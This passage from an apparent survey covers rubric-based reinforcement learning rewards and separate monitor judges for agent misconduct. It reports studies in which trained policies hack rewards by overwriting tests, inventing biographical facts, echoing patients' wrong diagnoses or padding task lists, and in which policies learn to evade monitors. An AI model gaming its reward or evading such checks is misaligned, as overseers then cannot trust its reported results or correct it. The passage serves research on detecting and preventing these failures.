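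Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, reuse criteria on a larger scale. They first build a bank of rubrics, then select or rewrite training data to match it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tested a policy trained this way. The policy beat the model it was trained from on several open-ended benchmarks but did worse on two tests of instruction following. The lower scores may be because criteria meant for many prompts miss the particular demands of each one.

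A general criterion about safety can also be too easy to satisfy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that a policy can meet such a criterion by appending a standard disclaimer, without considering the danger. For example, a reply that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia could end with a reminder to open a window. A negative criterion, such as "nothing in the response could injure the reader", would be harder to satisfy this way, but like any broad principle, it works only if the judge recognizes the danger.

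### Learning from the policy's own answers

According to *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method called Online Rubrics Elicitation derives new criteria during training from differences between the policy's responses and reference responses. If the refund policy stopped checking eligibility while the reference agent still checked it, the comparison could reveal the missing check even if nobody had listed it in the rubric. The comparison would miss the omission if both agents skipped the check or if it covered only their final replies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also object that such methods react only to behavior the policy has already produced.

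A rubric written after seeing real responses is not always more complete. The checklist researchers compared checklists that a model wrote from the instruction alone with checklists it wrote after seeing responses of varying quality. When people rated the checklists for 50 instructions, the response-based ones scored higher for comprehensiveness (82 to 74). When GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500 instructions, the response-based ones scored lower (65 to 69). Training on the response-based checklists still produced better policies on two of three instruction-following benchmarks.

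Fan and Yoon (*MetaRubric*, 2026) also revise the rubric using the policy's responses, but they deliberately add no new requirements. They are concerned about "vacuous credit", which a judge gives for something the response doesn't contain. In their example, a patient asks how often to attend checkups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

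To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and removed everything that a particular criterion required. Among the responses GPT-4o-mini had credited when intact, it still credited 82.0% after the deletion. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 69.8%. When the researchers removed only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, so removing the required content lowered the rates, but surprisingly little. Adding a criterion for the eligibility check would therefore help little if the judge credits checks the agent never made.

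After each stage of training, a model proposes a clearer wording for a criterion, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". Fan and Yoon keep the new wording only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel, and if a separate review confirms that the requirement itself has not changed. They also put more weight on groups of criteria that the policy often fails:

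$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

Here $L_g$ is the policy's failure rate on group $g$, $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\tau_g}$. With $\eta = 1$, if the policy fails one group 60% of the time and the average is 40%, the first update raises that group's weight by about 22%, before applying limits that keep minor criteria from outweighing essential ones. An unlisted harm belongs to no group, so its weight stays at zero however often it occurs.

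Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, before training. It scored 10.6 after ordinary training with a fixed rubric and 13.0 after training with MetaRubric. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the final revised rubric and kept that rubric fixed, it scored only 9.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because they matched the errors the policy was making at the time. A rubric revised for one policy may therefore not suit another, though each result comes from a single run.

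The part of MetaRubric that comes closest to penalizing unlisted faults is outside the list of criteria. The rubric part of the reward is

$$R = \min(r, U) \times \frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where $r$ is the score on the criteria, $U$ is the judge's rating of how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole, and $Q$ is the lowest of its ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. All of these run from 0 to 1. A response that earns 0.9 on the criteria but only 0.5 for support gets at most 0.5, so a false claim can cost reward even if no criterion mentions it. However, an agent that truthfully reported paying a refund without checking eligibility would lose nothing, because its claims would all be supported.

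### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* looks for gaps in a rubric before training begins. A language model writes bad answers that the rubric would pass, and other models repair the rubric. In one example, a rubric checks only whether the answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

Each round has four steps:

1. An attacker model reads the task and the rubric, writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it.
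2. The judge grades the answer on each criterion. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge reads the task, the answer and the attacker's explanation, but not the criteria or the scores. It decides whether the fault is really there and whether it substantially harms the completion of the task.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

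The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The third step matters most for unlisted harms because it hides the rubric from the quality judge. A judge that knew the answer met every criterion might conclude that the answer was good. Similarly, in the robot experiments, Gemini passed most of the dangerous driving commands when it judged them against an empty constitution. Without the criteria, the quality judge has to compare the answer with the task. This is also easier than noticing a harm unprompted, because the attacker has already pointed out the fault.

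The quality judge also protects the rubric from false alarms. The attacker is meant to find faults, so it may describe a harmless choice as a serious failure. If the repair model accepted such claims unchecked, the rubric would gain criteria that penalize good answers.

The researchers measured how often rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine sets of questions. Accuracy was 70.1% for unrevised rubrics and 77.1% for RubricArmor's. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing an answer or having anyone confirm the faults, accuracy was 71.7%, and on some sets it fell below that of the unrevised rubrics. This supports testing faults on real answers before changing the rubric. No version let the quality judge see the criteria, so the benefit of hiding them is plausible but was not measured.

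The quality judge's question also covers only harm to the task. An agent that refunds a customer without checking eligibility has done what the customer asked. The judge is instructed not to impose requirements that the task doesn't support, so it should reject the attacker's complaint unless the task description includes the company's rules. It might also dismiss a complaint that the agent cancelled a stranger's order, because the customer still got the refund. Asking the judge about harm to anyone would be a small change to the prompt, but the researchers did not try it.

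A successful repair may also add only a small penalty. RubricArmor gives every criterion equal weight and requires only that the bad answer no longer get full marks. If it added the eligibility check to the three refund criteria, a run that skipped the check would score 3/4, the same as a careful run that left the ticket open.

On one benchmark, the repairs raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small policies on 2,000 user queries, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On HealthBench-Hard, whose criteria were not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with RubricArmor's rubrics and to 29.6 with the unrevised ones.

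### How easily can a response fool the judge?

The same judge can behave quite differently with different rubrics, so *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits the judge and the rubric together. It checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges agree when they use them, whether the scores match human preferences, and how easily a response can exploit the wording.

For the last check, an attacker model reads one criterion and writes a response meant to score well on it while violating its intent. A verifier, which sees neither the attack plan nor the judge's score, decides whether the response really is an exploit. The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that succeed on both counts:

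$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{score}_i \ge 7] \times V_i$$

The scores run from 0 to 10, and $V_i$ is 1 if the verifier confirms the exploit and 0 if not. The researchers made 500 attacks per criterion. If 300 of them scored at least 7 and the verifier confirmed 200 of those, the rate would be 200/500, or 40%.

Agreement between judges was a poor sign of safety from exploits, since judges can agree because they all fall for the same trick. With rubrics from a method called Inverse CAI, Krippendorff's alpha between judges was 0.56, but 52% of attacks succeeded. With rubrics from Auto-Rubric, alpha was lower (0.32), but fewer attacks succeeded (30%).

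Roy and colleagues then had a model edit their own rubrics, for instance by adding a note about what not to reward or a cap on the score when something essential is missing. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. When they ignored agreement and minimized only the fool rate, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and alpha fell to 0.488. The fool rates are approximate, because a majority of three human annotators accepted only 72.7% of the exploits that the verifier had confirmed.

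The audit can reveal a loophole in an existing criterion but is not designed to find a missing one. The reply about cleaning a shower really is clear, complete and friendly, so its advice to make toxic gas would not count as exploiting any of those three criteria. Roy and colleagues say safety limits and hard policy constraints are outside the method's scope, and they leave using audited rubrics as training rewards to future work.

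### Is the missing criterion hard to think of or hard to select?

A model asked to complete a rubric might never think of the missing criterion, or might write it down but not select it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, separated these two failures using legal tasks in which lawyers review documents before a business deal. Experienced practitioners had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task. Without seeing those criteria, a language model searched the documents in several ways, such as checking each contract provision or following each company name across files, and produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task.

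| Number of candidates kept | Expert criteria covered, chosen without the expert list | Expert criteria covered, chosen with the expert list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The full set of candidates the model generated covered 87.6% of the expert criteria, but the best 60, chosen without the expert list, covered only 34.9%. Most of the expert criteria missing from the short rubric were therefore already in the full set.

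Part of the problem is the selection method, which favors candidate criteria that closely resemble others. A criterion the model wrote in six slightly different ways ranks above one it wrote once. This is especially bad for criteria about harm, since a rare but serious danger may well appear only once. PReMISE's method for discovering criteria has a similar weakness, because it discards those supported by too few examples. When a language model did the pruning instead, it removed useful criteria and made the list worse overall than no pruning.

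A developer could keep all the candidate criteria instead of selecting some, but the penalty for failing each one would then be tiny. With 400 equally weighted criteria, an agent that failed one would lose a quarter of a point out of 100.

Each new way of searching for criteria added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more candidate criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. For an agent's rubric, this suggests going through every tool and company rule and asking how each could go wrong, instead of repeatedly asking a model for more criteria.

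Models probably would not think of 87.6% of possible harms. One expert criterion, for example, is that a summary gives the total contract value of $43.2 million. A model can find that figure by reading the documents, but no document lists everything an agent might damage. The study also used only four test tasks, and the same model generated the candidate criteria and decided which ones matched the expert criteria, with no human check.

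### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric as it is but hides a random part of it at each training step. If $m_j$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that is hidden, the reward is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

The same selection applies to all responses to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

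Hiding criteria some of the time is meant to make superficial tricks less reliable. A policy might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because this satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt. If that criterion is hidden half the time, the summary raises the score only half the time.

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. The response that relies on one criterion therefore gets a noisier training signal. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

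They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them on new questions with independently written rubrics. These are the stronger judge's average scores late in training for Qwen3-8B:

| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| About 60% | 27.7 | not tested |

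The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout. Later, all the policies got worse, but those trained with dropout declined less. Dropout also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

Hiding a criterion has less effect when near-duplicates of it remain visible. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

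Rubric Dropout cannot supply a missing criterion, because a criterion that is not in the rubric is not in any part of it. With the three-criterion refund rubric, skipping the eligibility check would still cost nothing. (The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would hide nothing from this rubric anyway.)

Dropout could even weaken a safeguard already in the rubric. If a longer rubric had a single criterion for the eligibility check, dropout would hide it in about half of the training steps, and skipping the check would carry no penalty in those steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exempting criteria that must always apply, but did not test this.

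### Tests on harm

Most of these experiments measured answer quality, such as medical accuracy, instruction following or general helpfulness. MetaRubric and Rubric Dropout had no separate test of harm, and *The Coverage Selection Gap* measured only agreement with expert rubrics. The checklist and RubricArmor papers report results on safety questions, but only for scoring fixed pairs of answers. They do not report whether the trained policies became more or less harmful.

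On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, checklist scoring favored the right answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% and 90.5% for two specialized reward models. The score is probably low because the checklist comes from the user's request, so if the request is dangerous, an answer that complies may meet more items than a refusal. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* says that the method is not meant to replace safety training.

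RubricArmor did better, but its results also show that revision can backfire. These are the results for several ways of generating rubrics with the same model, where "safety" is one of the nine sets of questions in the average:

| Rubric | Average accuracy | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% | 89.9% |
| RRD-Uniform, which splits broad criteria into finer ones | 72.1% | 80.9% |
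| ChasingTail, which refines criteria by comparing good answers | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 91.6% |

RRD-Uniform and ChasingTail raised average accuracy but lowered it on safety, in one case by nine points. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop. RubricArmor improved accuracy on safety, but this was the smallest of its nine gains, although the unrevised rubrics already did best on that set.

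None of these tests shows whether a method can add a missing criterion for a particular harm. A more direct experiment would delete the only criterion that covers a known harm, run the revision method and check whether it produces an equivalent criterion. For the refund agent, the deleted criterion would be the eligibility check, and the method would need access to the agent's tool calls as well as its reply.

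## Does a separate check for misconduct work better than more criteria?

Another remedy is to keep the rubric unchanged and add a second judge. The first judge scores the task as before. The second reads the trajectory and checks only for misconduct. If it finds any, the developer lowers the run's reward or drops the run from training.

Let $r$ be the rubric score and $m$ be 1 if the second judge flags the run and 0 if not. With a penalty of size $\lambda$, the reward is

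$$R = r - \lambda m$$

In the first refund example, run B skipped the eligibility check but completed all three tasks. Suppose the second judge flags only that run and the penalty is 1:

| Run | Rubric score | Advantage, rubric only | Advantage, run B penalized | Advantage, run B dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, with check | 1 | +0.90 | +1.34 | +1.22 |
| B: complete, no check | 1 | +0.90 | −1.34 | none |
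| C: left the ticket open | 0.67 | −0.30 | +0.45 | 0 |
| D: never paid | 0.33 | −1.51 | −0.45 | −1.22 |

The penalty discourages skipping the check, while dropping the run only stops training from reinforcing it.

With this design, an unlisted harm can meet all three conditions for lowering the reward. The second judge receives the trajectory, so it has access to the evidence. Its task is to find misconduct, which makes the judge more likely to recognize it. Its verdict also changes the reward directly.

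Arithmetically, though, the penalty is a negative criterion with weight $\lambda$. Its practical advantages over another rubric criterion are that one description of misconduct can serve every prompt and that the penalty doesn't shrink as the rubric grows. The main training studies compare ways of using such a check but don't compare it with a longer rubric, so they don't show which works better.

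### The second judge has a list too

The second judge also works from a written description, which can have its own gaps. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a prompt for detecting reward hacking in coding tasks. The prompt lists changing test files, writing to the reward file, copying from the solution folder, interfering with the grader and fetching answers from outside. An agent that solved its task honestly but deleted a colleague's files along the way would pass this check.

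Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested a broader description in a simulated office where an agent has to record deliveries for a fixed set of orders. The agent sees a score, which is the share of orders on its submitted list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. It can also get a misleadingly high score by mistake, if it writes down the wrong quantities. A judge that can't tell cheating from honest mistakes would penalize both.

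A small agent's 60 runs included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. The AUC, in the last column below, is the chance that a judge rates a random cheating attempt as more suspicious than a random honest failure with an inflated score. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Check | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad definition | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
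| Llama 3.1 8B, two listed actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two listed actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt mostly made the smaller judge raise false alarms instead of missing cheating. The more capable judge was better at telling attempts with cheating from those without, but with only 14 attempts, its AUC of 0.80 could plausibly be from 0.66 to 0.93.

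Kezendirane then tested a form of cheating that no prompt or rule named. The agent added orders from outside the task to its list and completed them properly. If it had finished two of its four required orders, adding two others would raise its score from 50% to 67%. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding real progress. Across two prompts and two levels of evidence, 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra work but didn't count it as manipulation.

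With the action log, the smaller judge flagged all 25 runs with misconduct and none of the 25 honest comparison runs. But in every explanation, it claimed that the agent had removed required orders, which never happened. With additional structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs. The judge could have lowered the right rewards in training, but its reasons give a developer little confidence that it would judge the next unfamiliar fault correctly.

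All of these runs used one scripted trick, and Gemini ran with minimal thinking. Doing extra work is also a mild offence, and a judge might object more readily to a cancelled order. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that a judge can let an unlisted fault pass even when it sees the fault and has a definition broad enough to cover it.

### Finding one bad command among hundreds

Real trajectories can be much longer than these. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 runs in which agents worked on machine-learning research tasks. In 41 runs, the cheating arose naturally. In the other 128, a language model inserted cheating commands and adjusted the later output to match. The median run has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

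In HackBench, the judge has to return the numbers of the offending commands. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 69.7% precision, 72.6% recall and an average F1 of 64.9%. Muse Wonder's average F1 was 61.5%, and the other six models scored 53% or lower. Every run in the benchmark contains a hack, so it doesn't measure false alarms on clean runs. It may also understate how useful a judge would be for training, because penalizing a run requires only knowing that something went wrong. The exact command matters more to a person confirming the finding.

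Sometimes the trajectory doesn't contain enough evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model received the task, the trajectory and the outcome, and had to say whether the agent had hacked its reward. It was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers' labels also drew on the grader's source code and on records of whether an attempt had affected the reward. A developer can give a judge such records, but has to collect them first.

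### What happens when the policy trains against the check

A judge that works on saved runs may work less well once its verdicts affect the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B in three settings with deliberate loopholes:

- **Coding:** the policy could overwrite the tests that checked its program.
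- **Medical chat:** an answer got full credit for matching a physician's, but half credit if it only agreed with the patient's own wrong suggestion.
- **Biographies:** the reward gave detail twice the weight of accuracy, and the policy learned to invent facts.

The second judge's prompt described the task and reward hacking in general, but not the loophole. The study is therefore more relevant to unlisted faults than one in which the judge is told exactly what to look for. Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis could also injure someone, though the experiment measured agreement, not injury.

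In the coding setting, a simple penalty did little to prevent reward hacking, and most runs still ended in it. Policies can learn to avoid a penalty while continuing the behavior it was meant to stop.

The judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Wong and colleagues compared real judges with simulated ones that were given the truth but returned the wrong verdict in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. Simulated judges with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real judges that started out at least as accurate. A real judge makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so a policy can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors.

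Even an imperfect check can make hacking less rewarding than honesty if its errors are random. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests. If the judge catches nine in ten hacks and deducts 3 points for each, a hack earns 0.5 + 3 − 2.7 = 0.8 points on average. Wong and colleagues put an honest attempt at about 1.25 points, after allowing for failed solutions and false alarms.

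Four language-model judges scored about equally well on a test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once training began. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the second judge later solved 19.4% of the coding problems without the loophole, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Reasoning first helped one judge and hurt the other. Judges not used in training were not a reliable safeguard either. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three such judges fell by 30% to 34%.

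A larger or more frequent penalty suppressed more hacking but gave the policy more reason to work against the check. Dropping flagged runs instead of penalizing them helped when the check was a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity), but not when it was a language-model judge. Easier problems also helped, probably because honest attempts then earned reward more often. Without any check, the policy turned to hacking in all runs on hard coding problems and in 60% of runs on easy ones.

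For the other two settings, Wong and colleagues combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training prompts. In medical chat, the hacking rate fell by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of policies trained without the loophole, with no loss of medical accuracy. In biographies, it fell by 86.2 points, which eliminated the increase that training had caused. The average scores show what changed:

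| Biography policy | Detail | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Trained with the loophole, no second judge | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Simple penalty from a second judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Improved design | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The improved design stopped the policy from padding its answers with false details, but the answers were still less accurate than those of a policy trained with a sound reward. Fixing the reward works better than this design when the developer knows what is wrong with the reward.

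The results are encouraging for a judge that wasn't told about the loophole. However, Wong and colleagues set the judge's threshold using labeled responses from the same settings, which a developer wouldn't have for a fault nobody had anticipated. They also tested only one small policy, and the faults were cheating and poor quality, not damage to third parties.

### Separating the lesson instead of penalizing it

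A penalty gives the policy an incentive to avoid detection. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) remove that incentive by leaving the reward unchanged. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of parameters to the model. Ordinary runs update both sets, while runs flagged by a monitor update only the second, at double strength. After training, the developers delete the second set, ideally removing most of what the policy learned about cheating.

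The test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor could detect. With a penalty, the policy gave up the detectable kind but used another in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of its answers during training, but after the deletion, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. When cheating was impossible, the policy's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The deletion alone does not explain the result, because the policy cheated in about 22% of its answers when every run updated both sets and the developers still deleted one.

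GRAFT also prevented cheating that the monitor never flagged, which makes it relevant to unlisted harms. One possible explanation is that the policy had already learned a detectable way to cheat and had little to gain from finding others. But in six toy settings, the policy did use undetectable forms of cheating during training, and removing the second set still reduced them. Ward and colleagues suggest that what the second set learned from detected cheating carried over to undetected cheating, but their evidence for this is limited. Canceling a stranger's order has little in common with rigging a test, so there is less reason to expect lessons from one to carry over to the other.

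GRAFT has had only limited testing. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters on single-turn tasks, and the monitors were simple programs with known blind spots, not language-model judges. Ward and colleagues also chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in general. The method can also reduce useful learning, especially if the policy cheats so often that it never practices the real task.

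One larger experiment used GRAFT to train a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding runs. Half of the runs contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt explicitly told the trained model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for both the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating, so GRAFT's advantage was unclear. The model also learned by imitating recorded runs, which gave it no opportunity to learn how to evade a check.

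### Harms from something left undone

A second judge that looks for forbidden actions may overlook harm caused by a failure to act. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a required safety step that the agent has not taken. For example, an agent might decrypt customer records to repair a billing system, which its task allows, then leave the readable copy where other programs can find it.

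Such omissions may be more common than forbidden actions. Feng and colleagues examined coding runs that had passed all their functional tests and would therefore have received full credit from a reward based on those tests. Among the runs by the agent GLM-5.3, another language model labeled 56.9% as leaving an obligation unfulfilled and 30.0% as including a forbidden action.

Feng and colleagues' benchmark has 120 runs with unfulfilled obligations, nearly three per run on average, and 120 without any. Human experts checked the labels. The best existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49.0% of the unfulfilled obligations. Guard models, which developers train to detect unsafe content or actions, found at most 5.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model that Feng and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 57.5%.

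These figures matter less for training if the penalty depends only on whether anything is missing, because the judge then doesn't need a complete list. Claude Opus 4.8 reported at least one missing obligation in 93.3% of the runs that had any, and in 20.8% of the runs that had none. The penalty would therefore still apply to about one in five runs with nothing missing, and it could lower the reward for an obligation that the agent had met.

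The models found fewer obligations when more had accumulated or when the agent had taken many steps since the first one arose. They had to work out the obligations from the task and the run, whereas Mohammadi's judge caught every skipped eligibility check when it had the company's procedure. A developer who wants a judge to notice omissions should therefore probably give it the relevant rules, even if nobody can predict which ones the agent will break.

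### Checking the final state

An automatic check can catch some harms without a judge's opinion. It finds what changed in the database between the start and end of the run, then compares those changes with the ones the task should produce. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), any insertion, deletion or update outside the expected changes counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task. The authorization sets in *Task Success Is Not Enough* work similarly, but apply to each change the agent makes during the run.

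For a refund, the list might allow one payment of the right amount to the customer's own card, one message and a closed ticket. An agent that also cancelled a stranger's order would fail, even if nobody had foreseen that harm. The developer has to list only what is allowed, which is usually much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong.

That list can still be wrong. *StateForge* (2026) uses state changes as a training reward and gives credit for a required change only if the agent made it and the final value is right. *StateForge* notes that such a reward is only as reliable as its specification. If the refund system automatically writes to an audit log and the developer forgot to allow that change, a strict check would reject every correct run.

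A state check also misses a skipped eligibility check if the customer was due the refund anyway, and it may miss a reply that reveals someone's address. *Agent World Model* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving a judge both the trajectory and the results of code that inspects the database. But its judge assesses task completion, so a developer who wanted it to penalize a skipped eligibility check would still have to ask it about misconduct.
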